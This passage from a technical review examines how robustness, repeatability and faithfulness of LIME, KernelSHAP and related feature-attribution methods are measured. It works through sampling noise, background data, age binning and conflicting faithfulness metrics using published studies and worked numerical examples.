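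If a linear model has coefficients 3, 2 and 1 and the baseline is the average of each feature, an applicant one unit above average on every feature has drops of 3, 2 and 1, and their correlation with the correct slopes is 1. For an applicant one unit below average on the first feature and one unit above on the others, the drops are −3, 2 and 1, and the correlation is −0.76. If applicants are spread symmetrically around the average, the correlations average zero. A version of LIME that recovered the slopes exactly could therefore score about as badly as the one in this benchmark.

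The kernel width may have made matters worse. Pereira and colleagues set it to 0.1 to keep the explanation local, while the LIME package's default would be 4.5 for a table with 36 features. Suppose LIME moves each of the 36 features by about 0.1. A typical artificial row is then 0.6 away from the applicant, and with Euclidean distance its weight is

exp(−0.6² / (2 × 0.1²)) = exp(−18) ≈ 0.00000002

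With so little weight on the rows, the regression's penalty pushes all the coefficients toward zero, as Gaudel and colleagues found on the wine data at the same kernel width. The severity of the effect here depends on the spread of the artificial rows, which Pereira and colleagues do not report. They acknowledge that LIME is sensitive to the kernel width and limit their negative conclusion to the settings they tested.

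Unless the software rescales each explanation to a standard size, coefficients near zero would also improve LIME's robustness, because they cannot change by much. A single setting may thus have contributed to both the low faithfulness and the high robustness that LIME typically shows.

### How much of KernelSHAP's sensitivity is sampling noise

Pereira and colleagues gave KernelSHAP 200 samples per explanation, which is enough to cover every coalition only if the table has seven or fewer features. For a table with 36 features, the SHAP package would use 2,120 by default. For the dataset with 1,776 features, 200 samples provide fewer equations than there are attributions to estimate, so infinitely many sets of attributions fit the samples equally well, and the software returns one of them.

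A rough calculation shows how much noise this can create. Suppose a table has 36 features, and the outputs for the sampled coalitions typically differ from the best linear fit by 0.1. With 200 coalitions drawn in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights, standard regression formulas give each attribution a random error of about 0.02. The Euclidean distance between the attribution vectors from two runs on the same input would then be about 0.19. If the exact attributions are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, with zero for all other features, the exact vector has a Euclidean length of only 0.24, so noise alone would change the explanation by about three quarters of that length. With 2,120 coalitions, the distance between runs would fall to about 0.05.

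The published results fit this account. Ablation has no random step, and its scores in the lowest and highest F1 bands are almost the same. KernelSHAP's scores get worse on both measures:

| F1 band | KernelSHAP faithfulness | KernelSHAP average sensitivity | Ablation faithfulness | Ablation average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–55 | 0.57 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 95–100 | 0.28 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

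The datasets in the top band have many features. Complexity is measured as entropy, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of features, so KernelSHAP's lowest complexity in that band, 3.66, requires about 39 features. The lowest value in the bottom band, 1.10, requires only three. A fixed budget of 200 samples is less adequate for datasets with more features, so noise should increase from the bottom band to the top.

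This does not prove that noise causes most of the sensitivity. Exact Shapley values depend on the outputs for all coalitions, and some of those outputs may jump even when the ones used by ablation do not. Running KernelSHAP twice on unchanged inputs would show how much of the sensitivity is noise, because any difference between the two lists would be noise. Separate results for each type of model would also help. KernelSHAP's regression has no sampling error when the features' effects are additive and there are enough samples, so noise should be lower for logistic regression than for tree ensembles.

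Better settings would require much more computation. Average sensitivity requires explanations for the original row and its 20 copies, which takes 4,200 model evaluations per row with 200 samples per explanation. With the default number of samples for 36 features, it would take 44,520. Pereira and colleagues ran the whole benchmark on one machine with 14 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory.

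### Accurate models and reliable explanations

Pereira and colleagues also examined whether better models have better explanations. They found only a weak relationship between F1 score and the explanation measures, and it was sometimes the opposite of what they expected. For example, sensitivity tended to rise as models became more accurate. They suggest that dataset complexity matters more, and report a correlation of 0.71 between the number of features and explanation complexity.

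Since each band contains different datasets, the benchmark cannot separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the data. A fairer test would train a weak and a strong model on the same dataset. The correlation of 0.71 is also less informative than it looks, because the highest possible entropy rises with the number of features, which makes some relationship inevitable. In addition, one dataset with 1,776 features can strongly influence a correlation across about 32 datasets.

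The comparison between correctly and incorrectly classified rows avoids part of this problem because both groups come from the same datasets and models. LIME was less faithful on the misclassified rows in eight of the ten bands, KernelSHAP in six and ablation in five. The last two counts are close to what chance would produce. Amparore and colleagues similarly found that correct classification made little difference to the repeatability of LIME and SHAP for neural networks on a heart-risk dataset.

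### An inconsistency in LIME's sensitivity scores

For correctly classified rows, LIME's average max-sensitivity is *lower* than its average sensitivity in three bands:

| F1 band | Average sensitivity | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 50–55 | 0.134 | 0.132 |
| 90–95 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| 95–100 | 0.374 | 0.344 |

The largest of 20 changes cannot be smaller than their average, so the two measures cannot have used the same set of perturbed explanations. Separate random draws could explain the tiny gap in the first row, but they are a less convincing explanation for the gap in the third, because the largest of 20 changes is normally well above the average of another 20 drawn in the same way. The two measures may also have used different settings or scaling.

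This leaves the ranking on both measures unchanged, because LIME's averages are far below KernelSHAP's. But it means the gap between LIME's typical and worst-case sensitivity cannot show how often its explanations change sharply, and showing that is the main reason to report both numbers.

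## Experiments that change one factor at a time

In the benchmarks discussed so far, datasets, classifiers and settings all varied, so it is hard to tell why one explanation method beat another. Each experiment in this section changes only one factor: the random seed, the encoding of one column, the classifier, or the type of surrogate. Together, the results largely explain why LIME is called robust in some papers and unstable in others.

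For a method with a random step, an ordinary robustness test measures robustness and repeatability together, because the method usually draws new random samples for the second input.

### The seed-noise floor

A *seed-noise floor* is the amount by which an explanation changes when someone reruns the method on an unchanged input with a different seed. Suppose each explanation equals what the method would return with unlimited samples, plus a random error. If the two runs have independent errors of similar size, then

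observed² = real² + floor²

Here "observed" is the root-mean-square distance between the explanations for two inputs, "floor" is the same distance for two runs on one input, and "real" is the distance that would remain without sampling error.

In the hypothetical figures below, the attributions of both methods have the same overall size.

| | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: same applicant, two runs | 0.050 | 0.010 |
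| Observed: two similar applicants | 0.060 | 0.200 |
| Real change between those applicants | 0.033 | 0.200 |
| Real change if the applicants are ten times closer | 0.003 | 0.020 |
| Observed change if the applicants are ten times closer | 0.050 | 0.022 |

LIME is more robust here, and KernelSHAP is more repeatable. A robustness test on the first pair of applicants would favor LIME. The same test on the closer pair would favor KernelSHAP, even though LIME's real change is still only a sixth of KernelSHAP's, because sampling noise affects a robustness score more when the change to the input is smaller.

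### Rerunning with a new seed

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* describes an experiment on repeatability alone. It covers 50 rows from each of four datasets, with 50 runs of LIME and SHAP on every row. Each feature then has a distribution of 50 attributions, and the distance between two features is

d = 1 − (area under both distributions) / (area under at least one)

The distance is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation's *k-stability* is the largest k for which every two of the top k features are at least 0.9 apart. Two normal distributions with equal spread are 0.9 apart when their means differ by about 2.7 standard deviations. A single run would then put the two features in the wrong order about 3 percent of the time, if their errors are independent.

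These are the shares of rows on which each method had the higher k-stability when explaining a random forest:

| Dataset | SHAP higher | Tied | LIME higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Heart disease | 64% | 10% | 26% |
| Mobile phone prices | 84% | 12% | 4% |

SHAP also did better with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a support vector machine. On the churn and diabetes data, its values were practically identical in every run.

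High k-stability, like perfect robustness, is not evidence of faithfulness. A low score can also be harmless, because even a faithful method with a little noise will sometimes swap two features that matter about equally. The set of important features may be more reliable than their order. On the churn data, LIME's top six features were clearly separate from the rest for about 60 percent of customers, compared with about 30 percent for its top four.

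#### When SHAP does not repeat

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found much less repeatable rankings in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. The main difference is probably the background data. They drew 100 new background rows for each of five runs, while keeping the classifier and the input fixed. SHAP returned identical values on the churn and diabetes data, which could not have happened if each run had used a new background sample.

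The table shows the results for KernelSHAP with an FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data. Give Me Some Credit is a loan dataset in which 6.7 percent of borrowers became seriously delinquent.

| Dataset | Top feature differs between two runs | Top feature differs at least once in five runs | Top-three set differs between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 4.4% | 8.1% | 28% |
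| Diabetes | 5.9% | 11.4% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 67.7% | 49% |

One applicant in the German credit data had a predicted probability of 0.94 of being a bad risk. Over five runs, the feature "number of existing credits" ranged from 2nd to 11th in importance for this applicant, with attributions from 0.004 to 0.084. No feature ranked in the top three in more than three runs. This applicant is an extreme case, since for the median applicant, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

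Euclidean distance between explanations would not have revealed that the features were reordered. Hwang and colleagues compared these distances with a reference value for randomly distributed importance, and almost none exceeded it. But the reference value assumes a total importance of 0.4 for every dataset. For ten features it is about 0.125, while explanations on Give Me Some Credit were on average within 0.01 of those computed with the full training data as background. The reference value was therefore far too high to detect the changes that reordered the features. Many of those changes may be tiny in probability terms, but a lender that has to give its main reasons would still give different ones.

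Larger backgrounds reduce variation in the explanations. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of differing top-three sets from 49 to 19 percent. On the diabetes data, using all the training rows removed almost all variation, because KernelSHAP could evaluate every coalition of the eight features. On German credit, which has 16 features, KernelSHAP still had to sample coalitions, and 9 to 13 percent of comparisons still differed with the full background for most sampling methods.

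Another way to improve repeatability is to summarize the training data by 100 cluster centers. This sharply reduced variation between runs, but it also changed the baseline against which contributions are measured. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full background in 89 percent of comparisons using cluster centers, compared with 6 percent using randomly chosen rows. A user who looked only at repeatability would therefore choose the worse approximation of the full background.

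Hwang and colleagues also retrained the classifiers with new seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. Retraining usually changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did on the two small datasets, German credit and diabetes, but redrawing the background changed them more on the two large ones. Adding background rows cannot remove the variation from retraining, and should not, because the retrained classifiers may use the features differently.

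### Putting ages into bins

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) changed how a random forest received one feature, age. The forest was trained on UCI Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. Patel then froze it and replaced each person's age in the input with the midpoint of a bin. The bins had either equal widths or equal numbers of people.

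Patel explained the same 120 people under each encoding, running KernelSHAP three times and LIME five times per person. Patel turned off LIME's own binning because it would have binned age in the unmodified data too. The middle columns of the table below show the median change in age's attribution divided by the same method's seed-noise floor. The last column shows the share of people whose KernelSHAP change was "large" but whose predicted class stayed the same.

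| Age bins | KernelSHAP change ÷ floor | LIME change ÷ floor | Large KernelSHAP change, same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.23 | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 52% |
| 3, equal count | 17.0 | 1.15 | 90% |
| 5, equal count | 9.9 | 0.99 | 85% |
| 10, equal count | 2.4 | 0.10 | 45% |

KernelSHAP's change exceeded its floor in all six conditions, but LIME's did in only two. When Patel expressed each attribution as a share of the total, LIME's change exceeded its floor in only one. In the binned conditions, LIME's attributions varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much across repeats as KernelSHAP's. LIME's attributions changed a little in all six conditions, so without the floor, each result would have looked like an effect of binning.

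Binning may have affected LIME even where the ratio is below 1. Patel used the same seed before and after binning, which canceled out most of the sampling error, whereas the floor comes from comparing runs with different seeds. Someone who compared one LIME run before binning with one after it, without matching the seeds, would mostly see noise.

#### What the floor leaves out

Patel's repeats drew new coalitions for KernelSHAP, but apparently not new background rows. If so, the floor omits the source of variation that Hwang and colleagues studied. If the contribution of age had a standard deviation of 0.05 across background rows, two samples of 40 rows, the number Patel used, would typically give values about 0.008 apart. That is more than the median change from binning in five of the six conditions. KernelSHAP's result of six out of six therefore holds for a fixed background and might not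 hold for users who draw a new one each time.

Patel called a change "large" if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the variation between KernelSHAP reruns. KernelSHAP varies little between runs, so even very small changes could count as large. With ten equal-count bins, 45 percent of people had a large change and kept their predicted class, but the median change was only 0.0009, less than a tenth of a percentage point of probability. With three equal-width bins, the median change was about two percentage points, which could matter to someone reading the numbers.

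Binning barely changed the feature rankings. The median rank correlation between the original and binned explanations was at least 0.979 for both methods, and the top three features usually stayed the same. Rerunning LIME with a different seed changed its rankings more than binning did, with a correlation of 0.944 between seeds and at least 0.986 between encodings. Binning would therefore have had little effect on a bank's list of main reasons, but it could have noticeably changed the figure a bank reported for how much age contributed.

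#### Why KernelSHAP responds more than LIME

KernelSHAP responded correctly to the binning, because with three equal-count bins the forest treated everyone from 44 to 90 as 67 years old. Patel proved that KernelSHAP gives exactly the same values whether the binning is treated as part of the model or applied beforehand to both the person's age and the background ages. A 45-year-old therefore gets a 67-year-old's explanation, which is faithful to the input the forest received.

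LIME reports a slope here, and a slope can stay almost the same when a contribution changes a lot. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.01 per year of age, and ages are evenly spread from 20 to 80. For a 39-year-old, the contribution relative to the average age of 50 is −0.11. With three equal bins, 39 is replaced by its bin's midpoint, 30, and the contribution becomes −0.20. The output now rises in steps, but a line fitted across all ages still has a slope of 0.0089, only 11 percent lower than before. With ten bins, the contribution is −0.09 and the slope is 0.0099.

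Patel suggests a similar explanation, that LIME's linear fit averages across the steps. This is plausible if LIME used its default kernel width, which for 12 columns is about 2.6 standard deviations, so the fit would cover most of the age range. Patel also considers whether LIME's noise hid a larger effect. That seems less likely, because such noise would have increased the measured change, which was as low as 6 percent of LIME's floor.

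LIME's surrogate fidelity did not reflect these changes. Its median R-squared stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in every condition, including the one where the attribution for age moved well beyond the floor.

### Four tree ensembles under small input noise

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, compared how robust explanations are for different classifiers. They made 20 copies of each of 100 test rows, added 3 percent noise to the numerical features, and computed a score called CIES:

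CIES = max(0, 1 − average change in attributions / size of original attributions)

Both quantities weight each feature by 1 divided by its importance rank, so the top feature counts twice as much as the second. A score of 1 means the explanation did not change. In the table, the SHAP score comes before the slash and the LIME score after it.

| Classifier | Customer churn | German credit | Employee attrition |
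|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.954 / 0.829 | 0.973 / 0.791 | 0.936 / 0.745 |
| CatBoost | 0.903 / 0.800 | 0.969 / 0.713 | 0.961 / 0.652 |
| LightGBM | 0.879 / 0.810 | 0.930 / 0.636 | 0.936 / 0.524 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 / 0.812 | 0.894 / 0.654 | 0.808 / 0.669 |

TreeSHAP computed the SHAP values exactly, so the differences between classifiers are not sampling noise. Random forests had the most robust SHAP explanations on two datasets, and CatBoost had the most robust on the third. XGBoost ranked last on all three. Each forest has 200 separately trained trees, so crossing one split in one tree usually changes the output only slightly.

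The training data mattered as well. Only 16 percent of the employees in the attrition dataset had left, so Văduva and colleagues also trained each model after adding synthetic examples of the rarer class. This raised LightGBM's F1 score from 0.375 to 0.448 but lowered its CIES from 0.936 to 0.700. The forest's CIES fell from 0.936 to 0.772. On the other two datasets, no model's score changed by more than 0.06. Anyone who rebalances data to improve predictions may therefore need to check the explanations again.

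CIES partly reflects how stable the classifier's predictions are. Its rank correlation with prediction stability was 0.72 for random forests and between 0.33 and 0.44 for the boosted models. The lower correlations may partly come from a mismatch in scale, because TreeSHAP explains boosted models in log-odds by default, while Văduva and colleagues measured changes in predictions as probabilities.

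The 3 percent noise was also uneven, because Văduva and colleagues rescaled the columns before adding noise in proportion to each rescaled value. If the rescaling set each column's average to zero, a customer with a nearly average bill received almost no noise in that column, while one with a bill far from the average received much more.

#### Sampling noise in the LIME scores

LIME scored lower than SHAP in every cell of the table. Văduva and colleagues attribute this to LIME being noisier and more localized, but they do not report how much LIME's explanations vary for the same input. The scores therefore cannot show how much of the difference comes from a lack of robustness.

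The spread of scores between customers suggests that sampling noise is a large part of it. On the churn data, SHAP's scores for the three boosted models had standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.11, as one would expect if only some customers are close to an important split. LIME's scores had standard deviations of only 0.03 to 0.04, which is consistent with sampling noise because noise would lower every customer's score by a similar amount.

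Without rank weights, LIME scored only 0.05 for LightGBM on the attrition data, which means the typical change was about 95 percent of the explanation's total size. Such a large change from 3 percent noise is hard to explain unless many of the 31 features had small coefficients that were mostly sampling error. Running LIME twenty times on each unmodified row would show whether they did.

### A more flexible surrogate inside LIME

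Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, replaced LIME's linear model with a neural decision tree and kept the rest of the procedure. This tree starts as an ordinary decision tree fitted to LIME's artificial rows. Smooth curves then replace its hard splits, and gradient descent adjusts the curves to match the classifier more closely. In every test, the classifier was a neural network with four hidden layers.

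Bouyahia and Kalogeratos report repeatability, which they call "stability", separately from robustness, which they call "regularity". Stability is the average cosine similarity between explanations of the same row from repeated runs. Regularity is the average cosine similarity between a row's explanation and those of its two nearest neighbors. They measure fidelity as R-squared on the artificial rows.

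| Dataset | Surrogate | Fidelity | Repeatability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | Linear | 0.297 | 0.999 | 0.834 |
| California housing | Neural tree | 0.960 | 0.973 | 0.794 |
| Digits | Linear | 0.243 | 0.980 | 0.654 |
| Digits | Neural tree | 0.577 | 0.816 | 0.563 |
| Forest cover | Linear | 0.362 | 0.984 | 0.890 |
| Forest cover | Neural tree | 0.632 | 0.931 | 0.849 |
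| Wine | Linear | 0.321 | 0.999 | 0.830 |
| Wine | Neural tree | 0.518 | 0.998 | 0.910 |

The neural tree had higher fidelity than the linear model on seven of the eight datasets but lower repeatability on all eight. Repeatability was lower by less than 0.01 on four datasets, including wine. The loss was severe on digits, where a similarity of 0.816 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees between two explanations of the same image.

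Such variation usually arises because a flexible surrogate can fit accidental details of each random sample. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that the variation may even increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. This is unconvincing for ordinary use, because a user who runs the method once cannot tell whether that run was a good one.

#### Removing the noise from the robustness scores

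The repeatability scores make it possible to correct the robustness scores for sampling noise. If runs on different rows use independent seeds and repeat about equally well, then for cosine similarity

similarity without noise ≈ similarity between neighbors / similarity between repeats

On digits, the correction gives 0.654/0.980 = 0.67 for the linear model and 0.563/0.816 = 0.69 for the neural tree. On forest cover, it gives 0.90 and 0.91. The neural tree appeared less robust than the linear model on both datasets, but sampling noise can account for the whole difference. On California housing, the corrected scores are 0.83 and 0.82, so most of the difference disappears there too. More artificial rows might therefore improve the neural tree's robustness scores without any change to its design.

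An explanation method can be repeatable without being robust. DLIME, a variant of LIME without random sampling, divides the training data into clusters and fits a linear model to the real rows in the applicant's cluster. It was perfectly repeatable on all eight datasets, but the similarity between neighbors' explanations was only 0.51 to 0.84. Two similar applicants on opposite sides of a cluster boundary can get explanations from different linear models, which rerunning the method would not reveal.

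Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also prove that a neural tree's slopes change continuously with the input. The proof applies to one fitted tree, but LIME fits a new tree for each applicant, so the slopes could still differ abruptly between applicants.

### Why papers disagree about LIME

Linear LIME gave nearly identical explanations across runs in this last experiment, with similarities of 0.98 or more, although it was less repeatable than SHAP in the two earlier comparisons. Some of this discrepancy comes from the use of different measures. Cosine similarity depends mainly on the largest coefficients, while rankings also depend on the smallest. If one run returns (0.50, 0.30, 0.02, 0.01) and the next returns (0.50, 0.30, 0.01, 0.02), the cosine similarity is 0.9997 but the rank correlation is 0.8. LIME's largest coefficients may repeat well while the order of the smaller ones is mostly random.

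The size of the input change explains more of the difference in LIME's scores. LIME scored well when Piaggesi and colleagues compared real neighbors, but poorly when OpenXAI added tiny amounts of noise to the inputs. Both results are possible if LIME's coefficients change little between applicants but have a noticeable random error. That error would be small compared with how much other methods' explanations change between real neighbors, but it would account for most of the change in LIME's explanations when the inputs barely differ.

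LIME's rank also depends on the noise floors of the methods it is compared with. It looked robust when Pereira and colleagues compared it with 200-sample KernelSHAP, but fragile when Văduva and colleagues compared it with exact TreeSHAP, which has a noise floor of zero.

A robustness study can separate the effect of changing the input from random variation between runs by running each method several times on the original input and on its neighbors. It can then subtract the squared difference between explanations of the same input from the squared difference between explanations of the original and its neighbors. Reusing one seed for both inputs, as Patel did, takes less compute and removes much of the noise, but will understate the differences that users see when their runs have different seeds. The repeated runs should also redraw everything that would vary in practice, including SHAP's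 background rows.

Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so raising LIME's artificial rows from 5,000 to 20,000 should roughly halve the variation that sampling causes in its explanations. The extra rows would not remove a real jump between the explanations for two similar applicants. They also would not make LIME more responsive where its explanations are steady only because the fitted line hardly depends on the applicant.

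## Studies that test the metrics

Removing sampling noise makes a score more precise, but the score may still not measure what its name suggests. Faithfulness metrics are more doubtful than robustness metrics, because two faithfulness metrics can disagree about which of two explanations is better. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since the metrics measure different properties, and some comes from faults in the tests.

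### One prediction, three winners

To prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, Shanklin and colleagues use a model with four features, here called A, B, C and D, each either present or absent. The input has all four, and the baseline has none. These are the scores that matter for the proof:

| Features present | Model's score |
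|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All except A | 8 |
| All except B | 17 |
| All except C | 18 |
| All except D | 19 |
| Only A and B | 1 |
| Only B and C | 7 |
| Only C and D | 6 |
| Only A and D | 5 |

There are three candidate attributions for the score of 20. Infidelity removes one feature at a time, while the other two metrics use each attribution's top two features.

| Attribution (A, B, C, D) | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
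|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | A, B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | B, C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | C, D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first attribution matches the four single-feature drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The second is off by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity, the average of the squared errors, is 25.5. But keeping only B and C leaves a score of 7, and this loss of 13 is the smallest in the table. The third attribution has the worst infidelity, yet removing C and D lowers the score from 20 to 1.

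This is an ordinary model in which adding a feature never lowers the score, and dividing all the scores by 20 would turn them into probabilities. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict because the features interact. A matters most when the other three features are present, but A and B on their own barely raise the score. In a model without interactions, the loss from removing the top two features and the loss from keeping only those two always add up to the same total, so the two metrics must agree.

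Infidelity can conflict with comprehensiveness even without interactions. Suppose the four features add 12, 3, 2 and 1 to the score. The attribution (12, 2, 2.5, 1) has an infidelity of 0.31, compared with 9 for (6, 3, 2, 1). But the second attribution has the higher comprehensiveness, 15 against 14, because it correctly ranks A and B as the top two features. A bank that has to list two reasons would want the second attribution, while an applicant who wants to know how much each reason counted would want the first.

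### Three choices behind every metric

Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to how evaluators choose which inputs to compare with the original, assess the model's response to each comparison, and combine the assessments into one score.

| Metric | Comparison | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared gap between predicted and actual drop | Average |
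| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all the same size, moved to the baseline | Actual drop, paired with the set's total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Top features removed | Actual drop | None needed |
| PGU | Noise added to the unimportant features | Size of the change in output | Average |

They rewrote eight metrics in this form and showed that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The form covers only metrics that test a fixed model, so it excludes procedures that retrain the model.

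Metrics might disagree because researchers have different concepts of faithfulness, formalize the same concept differently, or measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the disagreement is mostly about how to formalize the concept. An attribution doesn't include instructions for interpreting its numbers, so looking for the most accurate metric would not resolve the disagreement. Someone has to specify what the explanation is for and choose the comparisons accordingly.

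The four-feature example supports this view because every number in it is exact, so measurement error can't explain the conflict. But one example shows only that conflicts are possible, not how common they are. The argument also doesn't rule out that a metric is a poor measure of the property it is meant to capture.

### Do the metrics give consistent results?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested faithfulness metrics using statistics that psychologists use to check whether exams and raters are reliable. They used the metrics to score four explanation methods, including a version of SHAP, on 10,000 test images and a neural network with 86 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also scored an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image without using the classifier.

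A reliable metric, in their sense, ranks the methods in a similar order from one image to the next. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings that agree no more than expected by chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha was 0.48, for AOPC with 100 pixels removed and replaced by the dataset's average color. Replacing them with random colors instead lowered it to 0.22. Alpha for the faithfulness estimate never exceeded 0.18.

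Low values don't prove that the metrics are wrong. One method might be better for some images and another for others, and Tomsett and colleagues had no true explanations to check against. Either way, an average score is little help in deciding which method to trust for a particular image or applicant.

Reversing the order of removal revealed a more serious problem. If an explanation is good, removing the *least* relevant pixels first should leave the output almost unchanged. This test ranked the methods in the opposite order to the usual test, and the edge detector got the best score. For SHAP, the drops from the two tests had a correlation of 0.77 across images, so images with good scores on one test tended to have bad scores on the other. A likely reason is that the model loses confidence on some images whichever pixels are removed, in which case both scores partly measure the image instead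 of the explanation.

Tomsett and colleagues stress that their results come from one model and show only that such metrics *can* be unreliable. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) found similarly little agreement between metrics' rankings of explanations on tabular data. They used five datasets, with a linear model and a neural network for each, and computed explanations with three methods and four baselines.

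They also tested the metrics on a logistic regression on synthetic data, where the true contributions are known. Starting from those contributions, they gave a growing share of rows another row's explanation. A valid metric should get steadily worse as that share grows. The area under an ablation curve, which tracks the model's performance as features are removed in order of importance, got steadily worse, but PGI did not.

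This failure probably occurs because PGI favors explanations that reflect the model's slopes, and a logistic regression has the same coefficients for every row. Another row's contributions identify the large coefficients about as well as the row's own, so shuffling the explanations should lower PGI only slightly.

PGI's rankings also depended on its settings. On a dataset of spam emails, one baseline for Integrated Gradients scored best when the number of disturbed features, k, was at most 11, another when k was between 12 and 41, and a third when k was higher. At the value of k that Barr and colleagues examined, PGI with Gaussian noise ranked random numbers above one of the real explanations.

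*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes a number for this kind of check. A metric's *diagnosticity* is the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

D(F) = P(F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

In the loan example, the correct order of importance is debts, employment, online, and the other five orders are wrong. AOPC gives the correct order a better score than all five. Comprehensiveness with k = 1 gives it a better score than four of them but the same score as the order debts, online, employment, because the metric depends only on the top feature. Measuring diagnosticity requires already knowing which explanation is more faithful. Comparing real explanations with random ones avoids this problem, but it is an easy test, and a metric that passes may still be unable to distinguish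 LIME from SHAP.

### Grading ablation by ablation

A metric is circular if it repeats the calculation that produced the explanation, as the faithfulness estimate does for ablation. In the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, ablation often scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on this metric, and they suggest that the two share a similar logic. A score below 1 would mean only that the two calculations used different baselines or settings, not that ablation had described the model incorrectly.

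The score depends heavily on whether the explanation and the metric use the same baseline. In the loan example, changing the metric's baseline to a person with high debts and a long employment history lowers ablation's score from 1 to 0.24.

Pereira and colleagues consider selectivity a fairer way to compare ablation with LIME and KernelSHAP. Selectivity removes features cumulatively, so ablation's scores no longer determine the result in advance. But it still replaces features with baseline values, as ablation and KernelSHAP do, whereas the study's version of LIME added noise.

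A milder form of the same problem appears in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), which covers databases of several linked tables. Its fidelity metric ablates the top-ranked columns. Single-column ablation and the Shapley-based methods often scored similarly on this metric, while the Mask Learning method behaved differently. Ablation and Shapley methods both work by removing columns, so their agreement under a removal-based metric does not independently confirm that they are right. The paper's stated caveat is that fidelity metrics measure "predictive utility rather than exact content".

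### Rows unlike any real data

Most faithfulness metrics, like LIME and KernelSHAP, can create rows that could not exist, because they change some columns and leave the rest alone.

Suppose that high debts (a) and a high ratio of debts to income (r) always occur together in a bank's data. Three classifiers output a, r, and a × r respectively, so they make identical predictions for every real applicant. To test an explanation for someone with both, a metric changes high debts to low and leaves the ratio high. The output falls by 1 in the first and third classifiers and by 0 in the second, so the same explanation can get a good grade for one classifier and a bad grade for another.

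Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A developer who expects the data to change may want to know that the three formulas differ, but an applicant will never encounter the difference. A further problem with a trained model is that its response to impossible rows may be an accident of training. Sarpong and Commey cite research by Hooker and colleagues in which the model's poor behavior on such rows could account for all of an explanation's apparent faithfulness.

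Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute explanations for the training data and mask the features that they rank highest.
2. Train a new model on the masked data.
3. Compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after masking the same number of features at random.

ROAR masks the features that the explanations rank highest, trains a new model on the masked data and measures the fall in accuracy. If the explanations found important features, accuracy should fall further than with random masking. Because the new model is trained on masked rows, they are not unfamiliar inputs when it is tested. But ROAR requires a new model for every masking level, and, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, it cannot be used to evaluate an individual explanation. It is also unreliable when columns duplicate each other's information. If the original classifier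 uses only debts, a retrained one can switch to the debt ratio and lose no accuracy, which would make a correct explanation look wrong. ROAR therefore measures the information in the data more than the behaviour of the classifier under examination.

Removing one-hot columns individually creates impossible rows even when the original features are unrelated. Suppose 70 percent of applicants own their home, 20 percent rent and 10 percent live rent-free. A tenant's columns for these three categories, in that order, are (0, 1, 0). If the baseline is each column's average, as in Pereira and colleagues' version of ablation, removing "rents" gives (0, 0.2, 0). A tree that splits at 0.5 treats this person as having no housing status. Removing "owns" gives (0.7, 1, 0), which the same tree treats as both an owner and a tenant.

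Barr and colleagues saw the effect in their ablation curves. When they removed one-hot columns separately, the model's performance did not fall steadily, as it should if the explanation ranks features correctly. When they combined the columns of each categorical feature into a single feature, the curves came closer to the expected shape. Anyone testing explanations on tables with categorical data can easily make the same correction by replacing all of a categorical feature's columns at once with the values from a real row.

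### Models too confident to react

*Saturation* occurs when a model is so confident that removing an important feature hardly changes its output. Suppose a classifier gives an applicant log-odds of default of 8, a probability of 0.9997. Removing a feature that contributes 3 lowers the probability by 0.006, and removing one that contributes 1 lowers it by 0.0006. Both drops look negligible, although either feature could decide the outcome for a less clear-cut applicant. Measured in log-odds, the drops would be 3 and 1.

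Metrics that make small changes to the input are especially likely to miss a saturated feature. Sarpong and Commey give the example f = 1 − exp(−5x), where x is 1 and the baseline is 0. Replacing x with the baseline lowers the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, and reducing x to 0.9 lowers the output by 0.004. x would therefore appear decisive under ablation but almost irrelevant under a metric that adds a little noise.

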